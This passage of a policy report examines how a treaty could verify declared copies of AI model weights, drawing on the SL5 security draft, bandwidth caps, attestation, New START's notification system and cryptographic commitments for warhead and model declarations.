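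*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft and the most detailed public design for confining weights found for this topic. It is meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The assumed attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

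The SL5 standard is only at version 0.1, dated March 2026, and its drafters expect to revise it substantially. They wrote it as an *overlay*, a set of additions to the general catalog of security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency. Thiergart presented it at a July workshop run by NIST (2026), where RAND presented a standard for the third level, but being on the agenda does not mean that NIST endorsed it. NIST's own guidance on AI data centers is a separate document, and *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a legal alert from August, describes that guidance as an initial public draft.

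### Weight enclaves

Under the draft, a company would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. That network would contain *weight enclaves*, smaller networks for the machines that handle the protected weights directly. Training, fine-tuning, answering requests and research on the model's internal workings would all happen there.

Only code that the company has tested and signed can run in an enclave, and nobody can write programs there interactively. Research experiments that a model designs and runs itself take place elsewhere on the network. At least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone enters the protected area, and sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people.

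Each enclave must be in a single facility. A company can have several enclaves in different places but cannot connect them directly, so it would have to move a large model between them on encrypted drives. This is inconvenient for the company but useful for a registry, because every authorized move becomes a delivery with a date and a destination that a state could report in advance. A state could hardly do this for every transfer over an ordinary company network.

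The rule could be expensive for developers that train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large updates throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training might become infeasible. They mention carrying updates between sites once a day as a speculative alternative, and ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be secure enough to replace the drives.

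The ban on outside connections also prevents an enclave from serving models to the public. The draft's main use case is a company that uses its models internally for AI research, where less of their value comes from selling access. A public chatbot would need either a different design or an exception to the ban.

The draft lets the company decide which models need protection and has the company's own security officer certify the building. A treaty would have to change both choices. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of self-certification as an open question even for ordinary security, and a foreign government would have no reason to accept it.

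### What a cap on outgoing data does

The enclave's last defense against theft over a cable is a hardware limit on how much data can leave per second. The limit works because weights are much larger than most answers. Even an attacker who controlled every computer in the enclave could not send data out faster than the limit.

The time needed to remove a model is its size divided by the connection speed. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

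| Cap on outgoing data | 10-gigabyte model | 500-gigabyte model | 1-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB per second | 17 minutes | 14 hours | 28 hours |
| 1 MB per second | 2.8 hours | 5.8 days | 11.6 days |
| 100 KB per second | 28 hours | 58 days | 116 days |
| 10 KB per second | 11.6 days | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |

The draft gives no number for the cap, which depends on the size of the model and on how long a theft would have to take to be impractical. A developer might accept a few months if the model would be out of date by then. A treaty might need much longer, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after a better one comes out.

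Output limits are difficult because legitimate answers have to pass through the same connection. RAND's experts argued heatedly about them. Some thought the limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examines whether a public service could operate under an upload cap. It suggests that a company's best model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters, though it calls this ratio the main uncertainty. DeepSeek's figures from 2025 are much less favorable. Its two models, each with 671 billion parameters, together produced 168 billion tokens in a day. At that rate, their combined output would match the parameter count of one model in four days.

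At roughly four bytes of text per token, that day's answers totaled about 672 gigabytes, almost exactly the size of one set of weights. A cap high enough to let the answers out, 7.8 megabytes per second, would also let out a full copy of the weights every day.

Redwood Research proposes compressing the output with a weaker model that the AI company can tolerate losing. The company trains this model to imitate the strong one and puts a copy on each side of the boundary. Since the weaker model can predict much of each answer, the enclave only has to send the information needed to correct its predictions. In Redwood's optimistic case, this takes 0.1 bits per token. DeepSeek's daily output would then shrink to 2.1 gigabytes, and a thief using the entire connection would need about 320 days to remove the weights. Redwood estimated about a 25% chance that an output cap could cheaply stop everything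 short of a physical theft, and about a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defense.

A model that only employees use needs to send out less data. A thousand people reading without a break at 250 words a minute need about 25 kilobytes of text per second in total. At that speed, sending out a terabyte would take 463 days. But AI agents write far more than people can read, and in the draft's main use case, agents do the research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the models' reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only results, or high-level plans for weaker models to carry out.

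A treaty could also use the same hardware to make it hard for a state to combine several small sites into one large, prohibited training run. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections of a group of, say, 128 chips so that it can send out answers but cannot exchange training updates with other groups.

### How weights could still get out

A cap on the outbound data rate gives small files little protection. Rounding a terabyte model's weights from eight bits to four bits cuts the removal time in half. A 10-gigabyte model trained to imitate the large one could be removed in under three hours, and a 100-megabyte adapter in less than two minutes. The draft acknowledges the problem and requires other controls if the protected model is not much larger than the data that legitimately crosses the boundary.

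A thief could also hide the weights in normal traffic. Stealing them with a tenth of a one-megabyte-per-second connection would take 116 days, but would be harder to notice than using the connection's full capacity. Redwood suggests frequently shuffling the model's internal units, so that pieces stolen on different days no longer fit together. But each shuffle would also change the model's hash, which would then no longer match the declared one. The registry would need a way to record the new hash. Otherwise, inspectors would find a model that appeared to be undeclared after each shuffle.

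The limit on the cable matters only if guards can also stop people from attaching drives or carrying them out. The draft bans wireless devices and requires double-door entry chambers at every entrance and exit. Redwood would also scan everyone leaving, but it admits that storage devices without metal might get through. The draft's rule on moving large models also creates a risk because it gives some employees a good reason to leave with a drive.

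Some valuable information is too small for any of these limits to stop. A later report from RAND notes that research insights can leak through conversations or visible screens. Someone could use them to train a similar model elsewhere without stealing any weights. Training would still take a great many chips, so a chip register would be more likely than a cap to catch it.

### Encrypted weights and attestation

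Encryption can protect a copy that leaves a declared site, since the file is useless without its key. But chips have to decrypt weights to calculate with them, and an administrator could ordinarily read them from the machine's memory at that point. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that it usually relies on an isolated area of the computer that keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only for the calculation. This should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the operating system.

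Before sending the key to a distant machine, the owner of the weights also needs evidence that the machine has this protection, which *attestation* provides. As the chip starts up, it records measurements of the software it loads and signs them with a secret key built into the hardware. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature without trusting whoever runs the machine. The signed report can also include a hash of the weights, which Scher and Thiergart would use to match a tested model to the one in service.

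In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that uses attestation to control who can decrypt a model. It is meant for developers whose customers insist on running the model on their own machines. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the exchange:

1. The program that will run the model asks a *key broker*, the service that controls the decryption key, for a challenge that works only once.
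2. The machine's processor, and its AI chip if the developer requires it, produce attestations. These tie together the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a temporary key for receiving the reply.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the evidence is fresh.
4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can open it. Otherwise it sends no key.

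The single-use challenge matters because a dishonest site could otherwise record one good attestation and send it again from a different machine.

OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. Pogorelec points out that the demonstration anyone can try instead runs the broker and the model's program together in one ordinary process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The public test suite has 91 checks but skips the cryptographic verification of AI chips. Passing it shows that the software follows its own rules, but a government would need tests on the actual machines at the declared site.

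### Counting keys instead of files

If every stored copy were encrypted, a verifier could count key releases instead of files. The broker's log would record when each machine received a key, and perhaps the machine's location. An encrypted backup would no longer count as a copy for verification, because nobody could run it without requesting the key. A state could then make as many backups as it wanted without amending its declaration.

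Counting key releases in the log could overstate the number of copies. If every server requested its own key, the estimated 31 copies in DeepSeek's fleet would produce about 222 releases, and restarts would add more. The log would have to record which servers were running each copy together and when copies stopped running. Keys could expire after an hour unless the chips attested again, so that the number of valid keys would roughly follow the number of running copies. The Manifest already allows a developer to withdraw access, but a treaty would have to ensure that the software erased the decrypted weights when a key expired.

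The serious weakness is that keys are even easier to copy than weights. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so it would pass through a one-megabyte-per-second cap in 32 millionths of a second, and a person could write it on a piece of paper. If a state secretly kept a second copy of the key, it could decrypt the weights on machines that never contacted the broker, and the log would look normal. Encrypted files therefore still need to stay behind the cap. If they circulated freely, their size would no longer help protect them, and security would depend entirely on keeping the key secret.

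The two governments could split the key so that neither could decrypt the model alone. The SL5 draft suggests a similar split within a company for operations that need two people's approval. But a rival with half the key could stop the model from running by refusing to cooperate, and few governments would accept that for a model their researchers or armed forces relied on. Splitting the key also wouldn't help if the state already had an unencrypted copy. To prevent that, the chips would have to encrypt the weights from the first checkpoint onward, without revealing the complete key to either side.

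More speculatively, Scher and Thiergart propose running one small part of the model, perhaps a single layer, only at a monitored data center. Every other site would have to send its calculations through that data center, so the verifier would know about all use of the model without monitoring most of the chips. The idea fails if the state can recreate the missing layer, and a state that trained the model seems well placed to do so because it could keep a copy.

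### When the site belongs to a rival

A company protecting its own weights has to trust its management, but under a treaty the management may be smuggling the weights out. The guards who search people at the door work for the host government, and so do both of the people who must approve an operation. The government can get around the two-person rule by ordering both of them to make an extra copy.

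For this reason, Scher and Thiergart want security at the site to be an international effort. The draft standard requires two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, on connections between a company's sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Two governments could take the same approach to capping outgoing data. Each would build its own limiter, and all traffic would pass through both, so the stricter limit would apply and neither side could loosen it alone. The host would worry that the foreign device was secretly sending information home, but it could put its own limiter outside the foreign one and inspect whatever came through.

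Inspectors would also have to confirm that the building had no other cables and that nobody was leaving with drives. To do this, they would need access to a facility designed to keep outsiders out. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centers away from sensitive military sites, which would at least limit what else the inspectors might see.

These measures don't help with a copy that left before the inspectors arrived. If a model finished training in June and the verifier sealed the building in September, the state had three months to copy the files. To rule out such copies, monitoring would have to begin while the site held no covered weights and continue through training and every authorized transfer. For a model that already exists, the verifier could at best establish that no further copies had left since monitoring began. This severely limits the first declaration, because every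 model on the list will already exist.

### Whether to trust the chips

Attestation depends on hardware that a dishonest host could hold for years. The broker cannot tell a signature made by a genuine chip from one made with a key extracted from it. Pogorelec notes that researchers have already documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips. Thiergart and colleagues add that commercial suppliers do not promise protection against such attacks, and that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of their security. An attacker may also be able to extract data by combining several approved programs, even if each is harmless on its own.

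Relying on the chip manufacturer is also a problem. Under the draft, chips accept only software signed by their manufacturer, because altered low-level software could disable attestation. A government able to pressure the manufacturer could presumably get altered software signed. China would have reason to worry about this if it used NVIDIA chips, as would the United States if it used Huawei's.

One reply is that better hardware is possible. The draft points to a research design in which users don't have to trust the ordinary processor, and calls for protection that detects tampering and may erase the secrets. Scher and Thiergart discuss adding a secure processor to existing chips inside a tamper-detecting enclosure, and in 2024 thought that one version might take less than two years to design and test. But the hardware would have to survive an attack by the government hosting it, which is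 much harder than resisting a dishonest customer.

They also reply that access can often make up for weak technology. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and watch a model being evaluated without relying on a signature from inside the machine. This is slow and intrusive, but it would be available sooner. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as an important next step, but they were considering how a developer could keep thieves out, and the developer and the host usually share that goal.

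For a treaty, it seems wiser to use attestation for the routine count of running copies and to rely on the building and the bandwidth cap to keep weights from leaving. A state that extracts one hardware key can impersonate an approved chip, obtain the decryption key and make unlimited copies of the weights, while the log shows a single ordinary release. If the impersonator is behind a cap of one megabyte per second, though, a terabyte of weights still takes 11.6 days to leave by cable, which gives inspectors some chance of noticing.

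## Updating a shared list: missiles under New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons from February 2011 to February 2026. Until 2023 they also kept a shared list of those weapons. MIRI's proposed chip register follows this practice. Secure buildings and attestation can help keep declared copies of weights in place, but governments would still have to tell each other when a site opens, a copy is moved or a model is retired. The United States and Russia reported such changes for missiles in short standard messages, sending about six a day for twelve years.

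Each country could have 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 missile launchers and bombers in total. A missile in its launcher generally counted as deployed, while a missile in storage did not. The limit of 800 included empty launchers so that neither side could stockpile them and then arm them quickly.

### What the list contained

The US government explained the list to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Each country reported how many missiles, launchers and bombers it had at every base, and how many of them were deployed. It also listed related facilities such as factories, storage depots and test ranges, and supplied diagrams of the sites that inspectors could visit. It gave each missile silo's position to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude. A minute of latitude is about 1.9 kilometers, so the list identified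 each silo without giving an exact aiming point.

The New START list was shorter than a list of AI model weights and their copies would be. In March 2012, the United States had 1,040 launchers and bombers and Russia had 881, according to the US State Department.

Every missile and bomber had a *unique identifier*, a combination of letters and digits that the country never reused and could not change after declaring it. Each country chose how to mark its missiles and bombers, and the United States planned to use the tail numbers already painted on its bombers. The identifier normally went on the missile's first stage. Inspectors could not see it there if the missile was inside a launch canister or a silo, so the country had to repeat it on the canister, and on or near the launcher.

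Under START I, an earlier treaty, notices of changes gave identifiers only for missiles intended for mobile launchers, according to the US State Department's *Notification Protocol*.

The list also distinguished where a bomber was *based* from where it was *located*. A bomber visiting another airfield stayed on its home base's total, and the country sent a notice if the visit lasted more than 24 hours. This kept the same aircraft from being counted twice and a short trip from looking like a permanent transfer.

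Neither government could publish identifiers, coordinates or site diagrams supplied by the other without the other's permission, but both could publish the overall totals. A weights registry could likewise make the number of covered models public and keep the hashes and addresses confidential. A state that also wanted to hide these details from the other government would need some form of hidden declaration.

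### Notices and full updates

The countries had to exchange their first complete lists by March 22, 2011, 45 days after the treaty entered into force. After that, each country sent a complete new list every six months, within 30 days of the end of the period. Between lists, each country had five days to report any change, such as a new silo, a missile taken out of its launcher or a shipment to another base.

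Warheads were an exception. A country could add or remove them without sending a notice, and reported only the total every six months. The treaty did not require continuous tracking of every number, even though it covered few weapons and they were slow to move.

The two countries exchanged these notices through government offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each country. The US Department of Defense has published the standard forms, numbered up to 43. A notice headed "RNC/SOA 15-0231/9", for example, would be Russia's 231st notice of 2015, written on form 9. If number 0233 arrived right after 0231, the Americans would know they had missed one. Each notice also cited any earlier notices about the same events, so officials could trace a missile's history backward.

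A notice of a change had to give both the change and the new total. If American records showed 12 missiles at a Russian base, and a notice then reported one arrival and a total of 14, one of the two governments must have made a mistake. The governments had separate forms for asking about an unclear notice and for correcting it. The six-monthly lists allowed the same check on everything at once, because any difference from the running record pointed to a missing or faulty notice.

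*New START Treaty Implementation Update*, a 2012 State Department publication, put the number of notices so far at over 2,300. The total had passed 25,000 by early 2023. The increase averages roughly 2,100 notices a year, or about one a year for each launcher and bomber on the list in 2012.

### One missile from factory to destruction

The table follows a hypothetical Russian solid-fueled missile through a life shortened to one year, though real missiles stay in service for decades.

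| Event | Date | Form | Notice due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the factory | March 10 | 9 | By March 8 (48 hours before) |
| Arrives at base A | March 24 | 3 | By March 29 |
| Goes into a launcher | June 1 | 3 | By June 6 |
| Comes out of the launcher | August 3 | 3 | By August 8 |
| Arrives at base B | August 20 | 3 | By August 25 |
| Russia plans to destroy it | For November 16 | 21 | By October 17 (30 days before) |
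| Destruction begins | November 16 | 22 | By November 21 |
| Destruction ends | November 20 | 23 | By November 25 |

The missile became subject to the treaty when it left the factory. The 48-hour notice gave the Americans time to watch for it by satellite. They also had some chance of seeing a missile that left without notice.

On August 20 the total at base B rose by one missile, and Russia also had to report that base A had one fewer. The journey could take at most 30 days, so a country could not keep missiles permanently in transit between bases.

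Russia would also have included the missile in its annual plan for destroying or converting weapons, due by January 20. If Russia had instead fired the missile in a test, it would have given notice before the launch and again within five days after it, and the launch would have removed the missile from the list.

A closed base stayed on the list as a "formerly declared" facility, and inspectors could still visit it to check that no weapons had come back.

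### How inspectors used the list

Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be at active bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, and the other eight at places such as storage depots, test ranges and closed facilities.

Inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice of their arrival in the country but did not name the site. After they landed, the team leader handed the hosts a form naming the base and the type of inspection. The hosts could not know earlier which base to prepare, so every base had to match the list.

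At an active base, the hosts first told the inspectors what was there that day, including the number of warheads on the deployed missiles. The inspectors then chose launchers or bombers to examine and compared their identifiers with the list. The hosts decided where the inspectors stood, but the identifier had to be readable from there. The inspectors also looked for undeclared missiles or launchers at the base.

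A modest number of surprise visits can be a strong check on a list of sites. Suppose a country has 30 declared sites, and the entries for three of them are false. If inspectors visit ten different sites at random, and a visit always exposes a false entry, the chance that they miss all three is

(20 × 19 × 18) / (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 28%

The ten visits therefore have about a 72% chance of catching at least one in the first year. But they cannot find weapons at a 31st site that is not on the list. To find those, the two countries relied on satellites and other intelligence. The treaty prohibited each country from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding weapons from them, although both could continue their usual concealment practices at missile bases.

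### How the exchange ended

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it was temporarily exempting all its sites from inspection, under a provision the treaty reserved for exceptional cases. Both governments kept sending notices and six-monthly lists, so for almost three years each received figures that it could not check on site.

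Russia suspended its participation in New START on February 21, 2023. The United States responded by withholding its own six-monthly data, notices and missile test data, and formally suspending inspections, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a future deal.

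Those six months passed without a replacement. In August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits and that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. The newspaper's source said the two countries were not discussing the subject. In late September, the Kremlin complained that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

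Two reports in Russian state media in November were slightly more encouraging. RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026) reported that the US ambassador to NATO thought a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible. Blinova (2026) wrote in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* that Trump, Putin and Xi had agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Neither statement commits anyone to exchanging lists again.

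### How weights differ from missiles

The New START list was believable partly because missiles are large, few and slow to build. A secret missile force would need factories, launchers, crews and test flights, and satellites could detect some of these. A secret copy of a model needs only a portable drive, so adopting the treaty's forms would do little to make a declaration of weights complete.

Some of New START's compromises also worked only because of satellites. Submarines under repair stayed on the list at their home base, which kept inspectors out of shipyards full of sensitive equipment. Both sides could accept this because satellites could generally track submarines. A state might ask to list copies of model weights held in a secret laboratory at a more accessible site, but satellites could not confirm where those copies were.

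Even honest reporting would be harder for weights than for missiles. A missile leaves one base when it moves to another, but when a company sends weights to another data center, the original normally stays where it was. A registry would have to treat every move as a new copy followed by a deletion, with a notice for each, and the deletion would be much harder to verify.

The five-day deadline would also be far too long. At six minutes per terabyte, a company filling one fast portable drive after another could make 1,200 copies of a one-terabyte model before its first notice was due. Master files and backups should require advance notice, as missiles leaving a factory did. This would be practical for models that travel on encrypted drives, as under the SL5 draft, and inspectors could watch a declared drive leave. Records from the limiters on a site's outgoing data could partly replace the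 satellites, since a very large transfer with no matching notice would stand out.

Advance notice would not suit copies that answer users. If a service like DeepSeek's loaded a dozen extra copies each morning and unloaded them each night, it would generate 24 notices a day, four times as many as the United States and Russia sent each other about their entire arsenals. New START's rules for warheads would suit these copies better: a limit, a periodic total, and current figures for inspectors when they arrive.

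Negotiators could borrow the treaty's approach to bombers too. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an exact count would have been zero, but the treaty counted one warhead for every deployed bomber. A weights treaty could count one copy for every group of servers set up to run a covered model, whether or not the model was loaded at the time. This would overstate the number of copies when some servers did not have the model loaded, such as at night, but it would remove any advantage from unloading copies just before an inspection.

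A treaty on model weights would also have to specify when a model first goes on the list. A missile goes on the list when it leaves the factory, but a model has no equivalent moment, because someone could copy a late checkpoint before training ends. The declaration would need to start with the first checkpoint that meets the treaty's definition, or with the training run.

### Numbering the drive instead of the file

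Identical copies of a model have the same hash, so a hash cannot tell them apart the way identifiers tell individual missiles apart. A hash is closer to a missile's type. Adding a serial number to the weight file would not help, because anyone who copied the file would also copy the number.

The treaty's rule on launch canisters suggests a way around this. Inspectors could not see inside a closed canister, so the treaty counted it as containing a missile from the time it left the loading plant until the country launched the missile or removed it for destruction. A weights treaty could number every authorized drive and count it as holding a copy from the time it first received covered weights until inspectors saw it destroyed. The count would remain valid even if the drive was encrypted and the host refused to open it. Storing covered weights on an unnumbered drive would breach the treaty.

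This would work well for masters and backups, which need only a few drives. It would be expensive for servers that store weights on their own disks, since companies would have to destroy those disks or get them cleared before using them for anything else. That is another reason to make such servers load weights from a shared store.

New START's rule for missiles kept in pieces would work badly for model weights. The rule counted only the first stage as the missile, so a country could not avoid the limits by storing the stages separately. The first stage is large and hard to replace. If a treaty counted one piece of a model as the whole model, a country could keep the other pieces undeclared and copy the missing piece in seconds when it wanted to run the model.

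### Keeping the record honest

New START's record-keeping rules would be the easiest to apply to model weights, because they do not depend on what the list describes. Numbered notices would reveal missing messages as well as they did for missiles. References to earlier notices would let a verifier trace a copy back to the training run, and regular full lists would expose accumulated errors. Former storage sites should also stay open to inspection, since a model could be returned to a closed data center even more easily than a missile could be returned to a closed base.

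These rules also make lying harder. A state that left one copy out of its notices would have to leave it out of every later total and keep it away from every site that inspectors might choose. That was a serious burden for missiles but would be a minor one for a drive in a drawer, so the record would mostly constrain how a state handled the copies it was using at declared sites.

If the exchange stopped, a weights registry would lose its value much faster than a missile list. Russia's last full update described its forces as of September 1, 2022, and a list of AI models from that day would predate ChatGPT. The Russian list was still a reasonable starting point for estimating the country's arsenal when the treaty expired more than three years later, because missiles take years to build and satellites could track some of the changes.

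## Declaring without revealing: encrypted lists of nuclear warheads

Under New START, each government gave the other a full list of its bases within 45 days. A state that fears an attack may refuse to hand over such a list, because it would show an enemy what to bomb if relations broke down. If the state instead offered to disclose its sites one at a time as talks progressed, the other side would suspect it of changing the rest of the list in the meantime, for instance by removing a depot it had decided to keep.

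*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed a way for North Korea to declare its nuclear weapons and related facilities without immediately revealing where they were. Earlier American plans had asked the country to begin by declaring all the locations. Under the 2019 proposal, North Korea would still write the complete list at the start, but its diplomats could bring to the talks just 64 characters calculated from it. If the talks collapsed, the Americans would not have learned any of the locations.

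Cryptographers call such a string a *commitment*. It must be *hiding*, meaning nobody can work out the list from it, and *binding*, meaning the state cannot later produce a different list that matches it. "Encrypted" is a loose word for this, since the string contains nothing to decrypt. The state keeps the list and reveals parts of it later.

The idea goes back at least to 1990, when the physicist Richard Garwin suggested it for NATO and Soviet conventional forces. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017), Glaser and Philippe urged nuclear powers to commit to their inventories before any treaty existed, so they could later prove the history of particular warheads.

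### How the escrow works

1. The state lays a grid over its map and writes an entry for every point, describing the site there or recording that there is none. At a resolution of one minute of latitude and longitude, which New START used for silos, North Korea has 151,200 points. Philippe and colleagues expected 100 to 200 of them to contain sites.
2. It adds a secret random number to each entry, along with another random number that the inspectors have supplied.
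3. It hashes each entry together with the two numbers.
4. It combines the hashes in a Merkle tree and hands over the root.
5. To open a site, it reveals the entry, the secret number and the few hashes that connect the entry to the root. Inspectors repeat the calculation and then visit the site.

The state must have made the commitment after it received the inspectors' number, because the commitment uses that number, and before it handed the commitment over.

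A state can also reveal a site's entry in two stages. The outer part gives the facility's type, coordinates and status, along with a hash of the inner part, which lists warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium. The state could therefore disclose that a depot exists months before saying what is in it.

### Opening one site out of four

Suppose a state has four storage sites, holding 12, 0, 30 and 8 warheads. Write H for the hash function, *r*₁ to *r*₄ for the secret numbers and *n* for the inspectors' number. The state calculates:

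- *c*₁ = H(*r*₁, *n*, entry 1), and *c*₂, *c*₃ and *c*₄ in the same way
- *left* = H(*c*₁, *c*₂) and *right* = H(*c*₃, *c*₄)
- *root* = H(*left*, *right*)

It hands over only the root. Later it opens site 4 by revealing entry 4, *r*₄, *c*₃ and *left*. The inspectors calculate *c*₄, then *right*, then the root, and compare it with the root they received at the start.

If the two match, the inspectors know that site 4 was on the original list and what the state wrote about it. They do not learn where the other three sites are, what they contain or that the total is 50 warheads. A tree this small does reveal that there are at most four sites. The map version avoids this, because every opening takes 18 hashes whether the country has two sites or two hundred. A match proves only what the state wrote, so the inspectors have to visit site 4 to find out whether it really holds eight warheads.

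The secret numbers matter because opening site 4 exposes *c*₃, the hash of its neighbor. Without *r*₃, the inspectors could guess entry 3, hash the guess and compare. With five possible types of site, up to 100 warheads at each and 151,200 possible grid points, there would be about 76 million guesses, which an ordinary computer could try in minutes. A secret number of 256 random bits makes this infeasible, since the inspectors would have to try each guess with 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers.

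Every entry needs its own random number, including the empty ones. If all four sites shared one, opening the entry for site 4 would reveal it, and the inspectors could start guessing the other three entries. The inner part of an entry needs a separate random number too, because its hash becomes visible as soon as the outer part is opened, and warhead counts are easy to guess.

### Who chooses the site

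North Korea would probably want to start with sites that the Americans already knew about. Philippe and colleagues point out that random selection would inspire more confidence, but picking random points on the map would waste almost every turn, because with 150 sites only about one point in a thousand contains one. The state would also have to number its sites, which would reveal how many there are, and then draw a number at random.

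In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) suggest that a state with no treaty partner could promise to leave some of its missile silos empty and publish a protected declaration. A public random number would then select a silo for the state to show empty to satellites. Neither the state nor its rival could steer the choice if the state made its commitment before the number came out. The report outlines a field experiment to test the idea.

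The map works better when the Americans suspect a particular place. They would name the coordinates, and North Korea would open that entry. If the entry listed a site, both sides would schedule an inspection. If it listed nothing, a special inspection would follow.

### A trial with invented warheads

A team from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, applied commitments to individual warheads. *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System* (Brown, 2023) reports that the team demonstrated its system on December 13, 2022, to 25 people from the White House, government departments, national laboratories and elsewhere. The team had made up "passports" for 25 American and 25 Russian warheads, recording where each had been, its status, its handling and some of its components. Each country would send the other commitments to these passports and update them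 as warheads moved.

Either side could then challenge the other to reveal particular details. It could ask about something it already knew from old intelligence without disclosing that it knew, so the other side could never be sure which lies would go undetected. William Moon, who led the technical team, compared this to the game Battleship.

The audience asked how the system would handle undeclared warheads, or a country that swapped warheads for something else. Moon acknowledged that it tracked only declared warheads and would still need inspections and testing by people trying to defeat it. He also argued that a secret stockpile would be hard to run, because its managers would have to keep it from conflicting with the official inventory. This argument is plausible for warheads, but much less so for model weights stored on a drive.

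Two members of the team later published the full design and code in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025). Each field of a passport has its own secret number, so a country can reveal a warhead's location without revealing its status. Each update also contains the hash of the previous one in a hidden field, so the rival can't tell which of the commitments it receives concern the same warhead unless a challenge opens that field.

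Every update comes with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation showing that a hidden statement follows agreed rules without revealing the statement. One rule might be that a journey can take no longer than the treaty allows. If a train takes longer because of a blizzard, the country has to flag an exception and explain it. Producing a proof took about 37 minutes on a rented server, and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. The system was slow partly because it ran both an American and a Russian hash function on everything, since each country might distrust the other's.

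Perry and Zhukov place the two hashes side by side. This stops a country from rewriting an entry as long as one of the hash functions is sound. It protects secrecy less well, because the rival sees both hashes and a flaw that leaked the input of either function would expose the entry. Philippe and colleagues refer to more elaborate combinations that also preserve secrecy.

### An entry for a model

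No state appears to have committed to a list of its AI models in this way. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Invented example | Could a rival guess it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | 64 characters | Only with a copy of the weights |
| Site | Data center 14 | Yes, from a short list |
| Copy ceiling | 50 | Yes |
| Status | In service | Yes |
| Hash of the previous entry | 64 characters | No, if it stays hidden |

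As with warheads, each field would need its own secret number. The state would reveal the site before an inspection, then the hash and the ceiling when the inspectors arrived to check them. The inspectors would learn nothing about models at other sites, and the state could not have changed the entry after learning of the inspection.

Satellites can see large data centers, so their addresses are hardly secret. The commitment would hide which models are inside. A master file or backup could be in any vault in the country, so its location is more worth protecting. Once the state opens that entry, its rival knows the address, but the state can move the drive the following week and commit to a new address, which it could not do with a missile base.

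Like an early declaration, an early commitment could also help a victim of theft show that it had the weights first, but without announcing the model at the time. States and companies could begin making such commitments without waiting for a treaty.

### Updates and their timing

The simplest way to update the list is to commit to all of it again. Philippe and colleagues suggest that the state sign each new commitment together with a hash of the previous one, which ties it to all the earlier commitments.

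The state should draw new secret numbers for every entry each time, even where nothing has changed. Suppose it changes only site 2 in the example above, keeps the old numbers and opens site 4 both before and after. The inspectors would see that *left* had changed and *c*₃ had not, so they would know that something had changed at site 1 or site 2 and nothing at site 3. With new numbers, every hash changes, so the inspectors can't work out which entries changed by comparing the hashes.

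A zero-knowledge proof limits only what the proof itself discloses, so the timing of a commitment can still reveal information. If a commitment arrives 20 minutes after a truck leaves a data center, a rival with a satellite can guess what it was about. Perry and Zhukov accept that observers could link updates to warheads in this way. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that a series of narrow compliance reports could reveal the rhythm of an AI laboratory's experiments, especially to someone who had data on its electricity use and hiring.

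Moon expected warhead updates to arrive 30 to 90 days after the event, which would obscure its exact timing but is far too slow for weights. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar problem with AI-enabled weapons, where a stream of commitments could show how many devices a country operates. It suggests sending the commitments in daily or weekly bundles, and notes that a Merkle tree can hide how many items a bundle contains.

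A weights registry could do the same by sending one root at midnight every day, whether or not anything had changed. The list could have 1,024 places, most of them empty, so that its length revealed nothing. A rival would receive 365 roots a year, about 12 kilobytes in all, and could not tell which days were busy. The same root should also cover each site's log of loads and deletions, to catch copies loaded and deleted within the same day.

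The proofs also look practical to compute. If a fleet produced 24 changes a day and each proof took as long as one for a warhead, a single server would need about 15 hours for each day's proofs.

### Commitments in AI verification

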